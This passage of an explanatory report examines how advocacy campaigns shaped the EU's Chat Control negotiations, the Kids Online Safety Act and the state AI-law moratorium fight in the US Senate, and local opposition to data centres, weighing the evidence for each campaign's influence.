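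Nobody measured the effect of the emails separately from that of the demonstrations. The best evidence that the demonstrations worked is the Polish government's reversal, which came within two weeks of the first protests there. The petition is weaker evidence of pressure on MEPs, because people outside the EU could sign it but could not vote in European elections. The rules also helped the opponents, because a single vote in Parliament was enough to keep the whole EU out of the treaty. Parliament could not amend the treaty, as Scoop's *European Parliament Rejects ACTA* explains, so MEPs who disliked part of it could not ask for a milder version.

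### The proposal to scan private messages

The next big European campaign of this kind has lasted much longer. In May 2022 the Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that opponents call Chat Control. Under the proposal, authorities could order messaging services such as WhatsApp and Signal to search their users' messages for images of abuse and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them.

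WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. To search such messages, a company would have to put software on people's phones that checks each message before it is encrypted. The Commission's draft included this method, called client-side scanning, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026).

Supporters point out that many companies already search unencrypted messages voluntarily under a temporary 2021 law. Their software compares each image with a database of known abuse images. A Chinese-language summary of the negotiations, *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), lists several of the supporters' arguments. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection charity, says that matching known images works and protects privacy. A Spanish official told other governments that Spanish organisations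 had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. The Commission says that legal uncertainty keeps some companies from scanning throughout the EU.

Security researchers had objected to client-side scanning before the Commission proposed it. In a 2021 paper, a group of them concluded that it amounts to mass interception on everyone's own devices. A Danish parliamentary committee asked ministers how they could support a plan under which strangers might look through parents' pictures of their children in the bath, according to a parliamentary document. The blogger behind That Privacy Guy, who survived child abuse, argues that encryption also protects victims. The blogger's testimony, which would not have happened without a private way to tell the story, led to convictions for the abuse of more than 20 other boys.

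The law needs the approval of both the Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member governments vote. In November 2023 Parliament adopted a position against mass scanning. That position would allow searches only as a last resort, with a court's approval and a time limit. The governments could not agree, so by 2025 the dispute over compulsory scanning was mainly in the Council.

### One engineer's email tool

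Denmark took over the EU Council presidency in July 2025 and made the Chat Control proposal a priority. A Danish software engineer, who gives only the first name Joachim, wanted to object and found it frustratingly hard to contact the right politicians. Joachim built a website to make this easier and paid for it without taking donations.

The site, Fight Chat Control, explains the proposal, tracks each government's position and helps visitors write to their MEPs and national governments. Visitors can use or edit a ready-made message, then send it from their own email program, so it arrives from a personal address. The messages are much like the form emails that congressional staff receive, except that no organisation sends them on people's behalf.

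This design protects privacy, but nobody has a reliable count of the emails. The site does not store messages or track visitors, so it has no record of how people heard about it. Even an accurate count of emails would greatly overstate the number of people who sent them. If 10,000 Germans each wrote to all 96 of Germany's MEPs, they would send 960,000 emails.

Some MEPs and their staff complained that the campaign's emails crowded out other mail. The complaints show that offices noticed the campaign, but staff may not have read many of the messages. Some Swedish opponents of the proposal recommended sending postcards instead, arguing that offices easily dismiss mass emails as spam. At least one person who used the site received an informal personal reply from a representative.

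Joachim credits the pressure with leading hundreds of MEPs and national lawmakers to publicly oppose the proposal within weeks, and with shifting several governments. The timing fits, but Parliament had opposed mass scanning for almost two years, so many of these MEPs may have been stating a view they already held. On 18 August, for example, the Greek MEP Fragkos (2025), in *Proposed Chat Control law presents new blow for privacy*, asked the Commission about the threat to encryption, but the question doesn't show whether any emails had prompted it.

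Fight Chat Control's users can't interact with each other on the site, so it isn't an online-first community. It can get many people to take the same action, and other groups can point their supporters to it when a vote is near. The Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works had already released DearMEP, a free tool for contacting MEPs.

### Why governments dropped compulsory scanning

To pass in the Council, the Chat Control proposal needed support from at least 15 governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. In 2025 campaigners counted 13 governments in favour, representing about half of the EU's population. Germany has nearly a fifth, so its support would have met the population threshold and left the proposal one government short of 15.

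Germany's opposition predated the website. In April 2023, according to a document from the German parliament, a previous government came out against forcing companies to detect encrypted private messages or weaken encryption. Germany and other governments then had enough votes to block such measures. The emails therefore cannot have created the blocking minority, but they may have helped preserve it. The position of the new coalition, which took office in May 2025, seemed less certain. The justice ministry was holding up approval, while the interior ministry wanted a compromise by October.

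Denmark planned a vote on Chat Control for 14 October, and many groups put pressure on Germany in the weeks before it. Signal called the proposal an existential threat in a statement about Germany's position. The German email company mailbox joined other European technology firms in an open letter against it. On 8 October, Germany's federal and state data protection authorities urged the government to keep opposing it (DSK, *Datenschutzbeauftragte fordern Nein der Bundesregierung zur Chatkontrolle*, 2025).

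Jens Spahn, who led the conservative group in the Bundestag, compared scanning chats to opening everyone's letters. Justice minister Stefanie Hubig then announced on 8 October that Germany would not agree to such proposals, according to TechRadar's *It’s official! Germany “will not agree” to Chat Control*. Patrick Breyer, a former MEP for the German Pirate Party and one of the proposal's best-known opponents, said this proved that "protest works".

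Protest probably did help, but the effect of the emails is hard to separate from everything else that happened that autumn, because the politicians who received them were not chosen at random, unlike those in Bergan's New Hampshire experiment. Germany's earlier position probably mattered most, because without it there would have been no blocking minority to defend. Security researchers and digital rights groups had spent years making the case for encryption, which Germany also gave as the reason for its position in 2023. The emails most plausibly helped by showing a divided government that many voters would notice if it gave way.

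On 30 October Denmark said it would no longer pursue compulsory scanning. The new text that governments agreed on 26 November dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages, but critics thought it would still put pressure on companies to scan voluntarily (Tsai 2025, *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, quoting one critic). According to the Max Planck Society's *More monitoring, but not more protection*, governments would also reconsider compulsory measures in future. Security researcher Carmela Troncoso and her colleagues welcomed the change but objected to other parts of the text, including age checks for users.

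Even politicians could find it hard to tell where their own government stood. In the Austrian parliament on 12 December, a Green member said Austria had agreed to Chat Control, and a member of the governing coalition denied it (Nationalrat, 2025).

### The dispute over voluntary scanning

The campaign then turned to the temporary law, which was due to expire in April 2026. In March Parliament supported a limited extension by 458 votes to 103. Later that month it rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228, as the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* records, and the law lapsed. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat had wanted to keep the law so that they could legally continue scanning messages, according to hi-tech.ua's *European Parliament blocks extension of private message scanning*. By contrast, the largest technology companies had mostly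 sided with the protesters over SOPA.

Governments revived the law in June with encouragement from Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola. Campaigners relaunched Fight Chat Control and aimed it at governments and Parliament's lead negotiators. The law went to a second reading, in which a text passes unless more than half of all MEPs, not just those present, vote to reject or change it.

On 9 July, 314 MEPs voted to reject the law, 276 voted against rejecting it and 112 didn't vote, according to *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups. Rejection needed 360 votes, so it failed despite winning more than half of the votes cast. Persuading an MEP by email to oppose scanning therefore didn't help if the MEP had already left for the summer and missed the vote.

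The opponents did win an amendment that kept end-to-end encrypted messages out of the law. EDRi partly credits the "thousands of people who emailed or called" for Parliament's wider opposition to mass scanning. EDRi has also campaigned on the proposal, so it has a reason to stress what supporters achieved. Governments accepted the amended law later in July, and it runs until 3 April 2028.

Emailers opposed both compulsory and voluntary scanning. Governments gave up compulsory scanning, which Germany's government had refused to support, and kept voluntary scanning, which Germany's interior ministry favours. The results therefore match Germany's position more closely than the emailers'. But voluntary scanning was always easier to defend, since companies had been doing it legally for years, so this rough comparison can't show that the emails made no difference.

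Negotiations on the permanent law continued through the autumn. Parliament wanted courts to approve searches of specific suspects, while governments argued mostly about how much voluntary scanning to allow. In October the Council's presidency said it had no mandate to accept Parliament's plan for private messages. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026) reports that some governments opposed orders aimed at particular users and others opposed orders that would lead to indiscriminate scanning.

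Encryption seemed safe for most of this time. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that by late November negotiators had provisionally left end-to-end encrypted messages out of the permanent law. A leak published on 1 December showed that Ireland, which now held the presidency, had proposed that the rules on voluntary scanning no longer explicitly protect these messages. The German Bar Association warned that companies might then be able to use client-side scanning (Reuter, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, 2026).

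Opponents again tried several approaches at once. Nearly 600 security and privacy researchers signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, and the German alliance Chatkontrolle Stoppen wrote to Hubig, asking her to hold the government to its promise of the previous year. Member states' ambassadors discussed the proposal on 2 December, and negotiators are due to meet again on 8 December.

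In 2025 a deadlock gave the campaign what it wanted, because companies could not be forced to scan messages until governments agreed. A deadlock now would still prevent compulsory scanning, but the temporary law would leave companies free to search unencrypted messages until April 2028.

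## Parents' groups, the Kids Online Safety Act and state AI laws

The campaigns against SOPA and Chat Control tried to stop laws by getting huge numbers of people to send messages. The American parents who campaign for the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) are far fewer, and they want Congress to pass a law. They lost their children to suicide, drugs or dangerous challenges that they blame on social media, and they have campaigned mainly by traveling to Washington to tell lawmakers in person what happened.

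Maurine Molak of San Antonio, a former accountant, had done nothing political except vote until 2016, when her 16-year-old son David killed himself after months of online bullying, according to San Antonio Report. She set up a charity, David's Legacy Foundation, and campaigned for a Texas law against cyberbullying, which passed in 2017. The foundation and Fairplay, a nonprofit child advocacy group, later started ParentsSOS, a coalition of bereaved parents.

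Parents with this experience seldom live near each other. Kristin Bride and Amy Neville lost their sons on the same day in June 2020, a thousand miles apart, and Bride told Sentinel Colorado (2026) that she had felt "totally alone" before they met. The internet helped with some introductions. In the University of New Hampshire's *Kristin Bride ’91 and Jennifer Libby ’97 team up*, Bride describes gaining an ally through LinkedIn after the ally heard Bride's name at an event. Because its members live all over the country, ParentsSOS is a national network rather than an in-person chapter, but it lobbies face to face.

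By 2024 Molak had made seven trips to Washington in 18 months and met more than ten lawmakers on each, according to California Insider's *‘We Can Save Lives’*. Constituents in the CREDO experiment met their representative about one time in forty. Lawmakers who agreed to meet the parents may already have been sympathetic, but few volunteers get anything like this access. The visits also signaled strong commitment because they demanded so much of the parents. Molak said it was exhausting to "share the worst time of my entire life over and over".

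### What the bill would do and who opposes it

Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, are KOSA's main sponsors. Its central provision, a "duty of care", would require social media, gaming, messaging and video streaming companies to take reasonable care, when designing their services, to reduce listed harms to minors, including certain mental health disorders, drug abuse and sexual abuse. Children and parents could also turn off features such as infinite scroll and opt out of algorithmic recommendations (CT Mirror, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce the law.

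Civil liberties groups think the duty of care would lead to censorship. A company facing large fines might remove anything that could count as harmful, including lawful material about being gay or eating healthily. It would also need to know which users are children, so it might ask everyone for identity documents or a face scan. Blumenthal replies that KOSA regulates design, not content, but the two are hard to separate when the design is an algorithm that chooses what a child sees. Some LGBT groups dropped their opposition after the sponsors revised the bill, while others still fear it would cut vulnerable teenagers off from help.

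Opponents of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) have lobbied in person too. Days before the Senate voted on the bill in July 2024, the American Civil Liberties Union brought more than 300 high school students to the Capitol to argue against it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Fight for the Future, which both helped defeat SOPA, also campaigned against KOSA.

San Antonio Report says that technology companies spent $51 million in 2024 trying to block KOSA. American lobbying disclosures don't break spending down by bill, so some of that money probably went to other issues. The companies reportedly warned liberal lawmakers that the bill would hide LGBT information and told conservatives that it would censor opposition to abortion. But Microsoft and X supported the bill.

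### The Senate vote and the Speaker

The sponsors introduced KOSA in 2022, and a Senate committee approved it that July. Parents came to Washington at the end of the year to see Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and others, according to The Hill's *Grieving parents push for kids’ online safety bills during lame duck*, but the bill went no further.

In January 2024 parents holding photographs of their children filled the gallery at a Senate hearing with the heads of five technology companies. A senator asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to apologise to them, and he did. A week later ParentsSOS sent Schumer a letter from more than 250 families and published it as a full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal (Fairplay, *After Landmark Hearing, Parents Look to Schumer*, 2024). In July the Senate passed KOSA by 91 votes to 3, with Ron Wyden, who had held up PIPA, among the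 three who voted against it.

The parents probably deserve some credit for the vote, particularly its timing, because they had aimed their appeal at Schumer, who controlled the Senate's schedule. Their cause was also unusually popular. In a poll that supporters cited, 88% of Americans wanted Congress to act on the harm social media does to young people.

In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson had similar control over the schedule. He called parts of KOSA "very problematic" and said Congress had to be sure it did not allow violations of free speech. By December, ParentsSOS had been asking him for a meeting for nine months without getting one. A meeting might not have been enough, since Representative Chip Roy of Texas met Molak several times and still opposed the bill. Johnson never called a vote, and KOSA expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

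Some parents then put more effort into state laws. Todd Minor, whose son Matthew died at 12 after trying a "blackout challenge" from TikTok, had been lobbying in both Maryland and Washington. In Tech Policy Press' *Turning Grief into Action* (2025), he wrote that parents were "finding renewed energy in state-level initiatives". So when Congress considered overriding state laws later that year, the parents stood to lose the protections they had found easier to win.

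### What moved the Senate on state AI laws

In the spring of 2025, Republican leaders added a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI to President Trump's tax and spending bill. Technology companies and several of Trump's advisers argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American firms in their competition with China. Senate rules restrict such bills to budget matters, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to federal grants. This backfired, according to Axios (2025). Opponents warned that states that regulated AI could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband fund, not just of the $500 million meant for AI.

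On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That margin greatly overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to remove it once he knew he had lost. Four Republican senators, including Blackburn, had opposed the provision from the start, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. With the 47 Democrats, they had 51 votes to remove it. If Blackburn had switched sides, the amendment would have failed in a 50–50 tie.

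On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn agreed with Cruz on a five-year moratorium on state AI laws, with exceptions for laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names and likenesses. Critics then noticed that the exceptions would not protect a state law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company could use that clause against almost any law, including Tennessee's protections for children and musicians. Blackburn withdrew from the agreement on Monday night.

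Several groups could claim to have changed her mind:

- State officials had the widest support. Inside Privacy counted 40 attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states against the moratorium. But they had mostly spoken out before Blackburn made the deal, so their opposition can't fully explain why she left it a day later.
- Children's groups attacked the deal itself. The Senate Commerce Committee published a collection of statements against it, including one from a coalition of more than 130 organisations concerned with children's online safety.
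- Conservative media attacked it at the same time. The activist Mike Davis appeared on Steve Bannon's podcast and urged viewers to call their senators, according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Davis also said he had texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral. *Senate drops plan to ban state AI laws* attributes Blackburn's reversal mainly to Bannon and Davis.

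Blackburn's explanations support more than one of these accounts. The Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart* reports that when she withdrew from the deal, she said it could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". In a later article, *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, she cited the attorneys general and governors. She did not credit a podcast, though politicians seldom credit podcasts.

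The best evidence for the parents' influence is Blackburn's statement that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed federal protections "like the Kids Online Safety Act". The parents had been working with her on that bill for about three years, and the moratorium's supporters had tried to win her over with an exception for children's safety. But she reversed her position within a day, and the new pressure that day came from conservative media as well as children's groups. The parents had probably helped to make child safety a condition of her support, and the conservative backlash made it much harder for her to accept a weak version of it. It is not known how many constituents called or whether their calls mattered.

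### Later attempts to override the states

By November 2025, Republicans were looking for another bill where they could attach language similar to the moratorium, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Late that year, Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In return, the largest AI companies would have to undergo audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that trade unions and consumer groups objected, and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

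The White House was meanwhile trying to combine limits on state AI laws with children's online safety in one package. The offer was difficult for the parents because it might have got KOSA passed while overriding state laws. Children's safety groups were uncomfortable with it, and the White House was divided over how many state laws to override, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). Meta, by contrast, dropped its opposition to KOSA after reports of the package, according to a Fight for the Future statement in The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills, and a potential giveaway*.

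In August, the Senate Commerce Committee postponed work on a broader AI bill until after its summer break. At the end of November, the Electronic Privacy Information Center was still arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The center had contested every federal attempt to do so since the previous December.

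### The House bill of 2026

House Republicans had brought back KOSA in December 2025, but their version left out the duty of care and overrode state laws on children's safety. Molak objected to both changes. In a statement published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), she said parents had asked for the duty of care "in every meeting" for three years.

In March 2026 a jury in New Mexico found Meta liable for enabling child sexual abuse on its platforms, and one in California found Meta and YouTube liable for addicting and harming a young woman. Around 60 parents came to the Capitol in April, planning to hand out copies of the companies' internal documents. According to Duffy in *‘Big Tech or families?’*, Johnson had met Zuckerberg shortly after the verdicts but had still not met the parents.

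He finally did so in May. That week ParentsSOS held a rally with 40 other organisations, where Cruz promised that his committee would pass the bill. Joann Bogard, whose son Mason died at 15 after YouTube showed him a "choking challenge", testified to the Senate the same week, on her fourteenth trip. Fairplay's director, Josh Golin, wrote in *Moms Get KOSA Commitments from Cruz, Johnson* that the Speaker had committed to getting KOSA passed and had promised the parents a part in the process.

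Six weeks later, on 29 June, the House passed its version as part of a larger package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. This version no longer prevented states from passing stricter laws, which resolved one of Molak's two complaints, but it still had no duty of care. Bride called it "a slap in the face".

The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session* says that bereaved parents played a "pivotal role" in the negotiations over state laws. But House Republicans also had a practical reason to compromise. An earlier version had cleared the committee in March with no Democratic support, and the fast procedure they used in June requires two-thirds of those voting. With 384 members voting, the bill needed 256 votes and had only 11 to spare. Democrats could demand changes in return for their votes, and the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, said the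 new wording was meant to let states pass stronger laws. The parents' visits may have influenced what the Democrats asked for.

Supporters of the duty of care had fewer ways to get around the House leadership. Johnson had objected to it on free-speech grounds since 2024, and civil liberties groups made much the same argument, so companies' money isn't the only possible explanation for his position. The parents could get a meeting with him and make a refusal embarrassing, but they had no obvious way to threaten his seat or his control of the House schedule. In May KOSA had 76 sponsors in the Senate, well above the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but that did not help it in the House.

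On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved the stronger version without opposition. During the meeting, a senator asked whether the parents in the room could stand and say their children's names. The bill then needed Senate floor time, which Majority Leader John Thune controls, and an agreement with the House. Blackburn has said the Senate "cannot and will not" accept the House's text. If the two chambers don't pass the same bill before this Congress ends in January, the parents will have to start again in the next one, as they did in 2025.

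## Local groups against data centres

The parents who campaign for KOSA had no way to threaten the Speaker's seat, but Americans who oppose a data centre (a building full of computers that run AI and other online services) often deal with officials who won by a few hundred votes. In 2026 these local opponents helped stop dozens of projects, and New York became the first state to pause the largest ones. Their record is probably the best recent argument for in-person chapters, although they were targeting decisions that were unusually easy to influence.

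### How a town approves a data centre

A data centre developer usually begins by securing land and asking the local utility for electricity. A large campus can use more power than all the homes in its town, so the utility has to work out whether the grid can supply it and who will pay for new lines. Residents may not hear of these talks for a year or more.

The developer also needs permission to use the land. If the zoning rules already allow data centres there, staff may only check the plans against the code, and residents have little say. Otherwise the developer asks for a rezoning or a special permit. A planning commission typically holds a hearing and recommends a decision, and then the elected council or county board votes. The council may also vote on tax breaks and on a development agreement, a contract specifying what the developer must build and pay for.

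State agencies issue other permits, and legal arguments matter more to them than the number of comments, as at the FCC. When a bitcoin mine in New York applied to renew its air permit, the state received more than 3,800 written comments and 100 oral statements, according to *Repertoires of Contention* (2026). Campaigners argued that the plant could not comply with the state's climate law.

A council can stop a data centre by refusing zoning, even if the project has everything else it needs. *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain* (Levy, 2026) quotes Maxx Kossof, an executive at a Chicago developer, as saying that even with power at a site, "it's futile because you might not get the zoning".

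In a council election with 600 voters, an incumbent who wins by 330 to 270 would have lost if 31 supporters had switched sides. Forty angry residents at a hearing could include that many of the incumbent's supporters, and they could also persuade their neighbours. In a congressional district where 180,000 people vote, the same forty would have little effect on the result.

John Higdon, the mayor of Matthews, North Carolina, told Levy that anyone who voted for a proposed data centre "would no longer be in office". The project would have funded half the town's budget, but residents packed the meetings, and the emails, texts and calls were "999 to one against". Higdon told the developers that they faced a unanimous defeat, and they withdrew the project from the council's October 2025 agenda. Much of this contact was electronic, and it probably worked because it came from people who could vote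 in Matthews, whether or not they attended a meeting.

### Monterey Park, from first notice to a ban

Steven Kung lived about 1,300 feet from a proposed data centre in Monterey Park, a city east of Los Angeles. The proposal had been in the city's planning process for about two years when Kung's husband showed him a social media post about it, according to LAist, a local news site. Kung joined No Data Center Monterey Park, which organised teach-ins, canvassing and yard signs.

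The post came from SGV Progressive Action, an activist group founded in 2020. In L.A. TACO's *How to Stop A Data Center in Your Backyard* (2026), one of the group's organisers credits an "existing network of volunteers" who could start work immediately. The campaign therefore recruited Kung through social media, but it did not have to build an organisation from nothing.

On 21 January 2026 hundreds of residents went to Monterey Park City Hall. After more than five hours of public comment, the council approved a 45-day moratorium on data centres, according to the campaign's petition on Action Network. Two weeks later it voted unanimously to draft a ballot measure to ban them, despite a developer's threat to sue (Streetsblog LA's *Monterey Park to Draft Ballot Measure Banning Data Centers* (2026)). In March the council put the ban on the June ballot. The developer withdrew its application around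 the start of April and said it did not plan to oppose the measure (Colorado Boulevard's *Data Center Developer Withdraws Monterey Park Proposal* (2026)). Voters approved the ban by 10,321 to 1,362.

The council never took a final vote on the project, so it is unclear which members changed their minds. But the city had let the plan advance for two years, and the council turned against it on the night the crowd came, so the crowd almost certainly influenced the decision. The 88% vote for the ban also suggests that the crowd was representative of local opinion, which people who contact lawmakers often are not.

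Residents elsewhere also connected online before campaigning in person. In Hermantown, Minnesota, officials had known about a proposed data centre campus for a year before the city released emails that confirmed it. Rebecca Gramdorf, a vegetable farmer, read about the plan in a newspaper, found other opponents online and ordered 100 yard signs. Levy reports that residents learned to protest and knock on doors. The project is on hold during a dispute over its environmental review.

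In Peculiar, Missouri, one resident started a Facebook group that attracted almost 1,000 people, about a sixth of the town's population, according to the University of Michigan. Members of such a group may interact mostly online, but they live close together and many already know each other. They have the overlapping contacts that Centola and Macy thought people need before they will do something difficult. The Save Darfur page had over a thousand times as many members but probably far less overlap.

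### Festus, where the election came too late

The developer CRG wanted to build a $6 billion data centre on about 360 wooded acres in Festus, a suburb of St. Louis, Missouri. Lori Merriman, a resident, started Wake Up JeffCo to fight data centres in the area (Black Enterprise's *Missouri Town Fires City Council Members*). On 30 March 2026 the council approved a development agreement by 6 votes to 2, though residents still didn't know which company would operate the site.

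Eight days later, all four incumbents up for re-election lost. Each had voted for the agreement, and one resident said turnout had more than doubled, according to KCUR's *Missouri residents opposed a data center. Their effort became national news* (2026). A fifth council member then resigned. Mayor Sam Richards, who supported the project, told the radio station KMOX that opponents had worked hard at "knocking on doors, passing out stuff" and that "it made a difference".

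Richards had already signed the contract and called it "set in stone". Wake Up JeffCo and four property owners sued to reverse the contract and the rezoning (KBIA, 2026). Residents also began collecting signatures to recall the mayor and the remaining council members, but the data centre was still going ahead in late April.

This is strong evidence that a local campaign can raise voter turnout and remove officials, although voters might have removed them over a data centre this unpopular without much canvassing. The residents' threat failed as political pressure, because the council either didn't expect to lose or voted for the project regardless. In Matthews, Higdon expected the council to lose, so residents there won without having to vote anyone out.

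A vote against data centres doesn't always stop them. The board of Saline Township, Michigan, rejected a proposed data centre 4 to 1. The township was then sued for exclusionary zoning (unlawfully shutting out a legitimate use of land), and OpenAI and Oracle have since broken ground on a $16 billion data centre there, according to the campaigners' *Data Center Opposition Playbook*. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, voters approved limits on future data centres by about 2 to 1 in April (Katzenberger (2026), *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*), but a $15 billion campus was already under development in the city.

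Officials can also make it harder to attend meetings in person. Emporia, Kansas, moved two council meetings online and dropped public comment after city leaders received death threats, according to 404 Media's *City That Arrested Person for Clapping at Data Center Meeting*.

### Counting the blocked projects

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a research project of 10a Labs, an AI security consultancy. It tracks local opposition and counts projects that were blocked or delayed:

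| Period | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

Fortune (2026) reports that the number of opposition groups counted rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by the end of March. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the number of blocked and delayed projects fell after March, which is a reason not to extrapolate from the first quarter.

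Data Center Watch sells its detailed reports, so it has some commercial interest in making the opposition look important. Its free summary, *Q1 2026*, does not explain how it decides that residents caused a delay. Projects also run late for other reasons. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* reports an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30% to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 might be late because of power shortages, permit problems and opposition.

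Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counts only cancellations that it attributes to community opposition. It found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, worth an estimated $64 billion, compared with seven a year earlier. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). These figures are more useful than Data Center Watch's for judging whether opponents won, but the two sets can't be added together because they use different definitions.

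Neither count measures how much less the industry builds. Suppose a developer offers a $5 billion campus to three counties, two refuse and the third accepts. A tracker could record $10 billion of blocked investment, even though the developer builds everything it planned. Daniel Aldrich, who studies such disputes, says in Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot* that developers facing organised resistance "don't stop building: They relocate". Total investment was still rising in September, according to *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026).

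### Virginia and the moratoria of 2026

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres, and residents there have fought them for years. In Prince William County, the main dispute is over the Digital Gateway, a 2,000-acre development planned near the Manassas battlefield. Elena Schlossberg, a local organiser, told Fortune (2025) that data centres had already led to recalls, resignations and primary defeats. She said the issue had never been partisan and that candidates of both parties now had to oppose data centres.

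The Democratic chair of the county board, who supported the project, lost a primary in June 2023. The outgoing board approved the rezoning that December anyway, after a hearing of more than 24 hours. In 2025 a judge voided the approval because the county had not given the public proper notice. Neither the election nor the hearing stopped the board, so opponents needed lawyers as well as public turnout.

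The opposition has since spread within the state. Neighbouring Loudoun County's board voted in September 2026 to pause new applications, according to the trade publication DCD, and in October a state senator proposed a three-year moratorium for all of Virginia.

Local governments nationwide had passed 28 measures on data centres by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later, according to a tracker cited in Lansing (2026), *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?*. The total includes ordinary regulations as well as moratoria. Many of the moratoria are short and give officials time to write permanent rules. Champaign County in Illinois, for example, adopted a one-year moratorium in April in response to residents' concerns about energy and water (Sultana and Ahmed (2026), *Beyond PUE*).

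States have moved more slowly. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium, on data centres of more than 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April, according to the Rockefeller Institute. New York's legislature approved a one-year halt on 4 June. Without waiting for the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order on 14 July that temporarily stops new projects needing more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026).

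The legislature had not sent its bill to Hochul by 2 December. Supporters want her to sign it because they think the executive order is too weak, according to Dalban (2026), *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*. A governor can also withdraw an executive order alone, but needs the legislature to repeal a law. Lansing reports that almost a dozen other governors, from both parties, have signed orders restricting data centres or their tax breaks.

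### The case for building

Supporters say that data centres bring jobs, investment, infrastructure and property tax revenue (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The tax argument can be strong, as the Matthews proposal shows. Some people in the industry complain that opponents spread false claims about water and air pollution. The Data Center Coalition, a trade association, told Levy that companies were discussing how to engage communities better.

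Building unions have a more direct interest because a large campus can employ electricians, pipefitters and other trades for several years, even if few people work there after it opens. In Festus, a political committee with union backing spent about $40,000 to support the incumbents, according to Particle News. Residents who weigh the construction jobs against noise and higher electricity bills may reasonably disagree with a union member who needs the work.

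Blocking a data centre can also be unfair to other towns, because the developer may move from a well-organised suburb to a poorer county that can't resist. *The Infrastructure Equation* (2026), a report on Georgia, warns of this risk to communities with less political power.

### Are chapters the reason?

Residents would have good reason to object even if nobody organised them. Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026) collected nearly 150,000 transcripts of local government meetings for *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing* and found 1,707 that discussed data centres. Land use, electricity and infrastructure were among the most common topics. Positive comments exceeded negative ones by almost 25 percentage points when only officials spoke, but negative comments led by about 60 points when members of the public did most of the talking.

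The exact gap is uncertain because an AI model sorted the comments, and it agreed with the researchers only 74% of the time about whether the speaker was an official. People who speak at hearings are also unusually motivated. But polls point in the same direction. In October, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, according to Trapnell.

The November ballot measures make it harder to credit chapters alone for opponents' wins. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local contests, approving 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejecting 13 measures that favoured development (Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Opponents are unlikely to have had an excellent organisation everywhere they won, so most voters probably needed little persuading once the question was on the ballot.

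Local groups also only need a project to be refused. Common Dreams attributes much of their success to municipal law, which lets towns block projects through zoning, permits and referendums. A council can stop a project with one vote, or sometimes by waiting, while the parents who want KOSA need both chambers of Congress to pass the same text. Tea Party chapters also met in person, but they could not make Congress reduce the national debt.

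The groups can still matter, because somebody has to notice an item on a council agenda, tell the neighbours before the vote and keep attending when the developer returns with a revised plan. "The Infrastructure Equation" also says that outcomes in Georgia depend more on local political capacity than on any consistent planning standard. This fits the idea that organisation matters, though a county with more capacity may just have more money and lawyers.

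A better test would compare towns that received similar proposals, with and without an organised group. Rauh and colleagues measured what people said at meetings but not what councils decided, so adding those decisions to their data would be a good start. For now, the cases are strong evidence that nearby residents can pressure a council, but much weaker evidence that chapters would do better than online-first communities in a campaign for a national law.

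### Little effect on AI law so far

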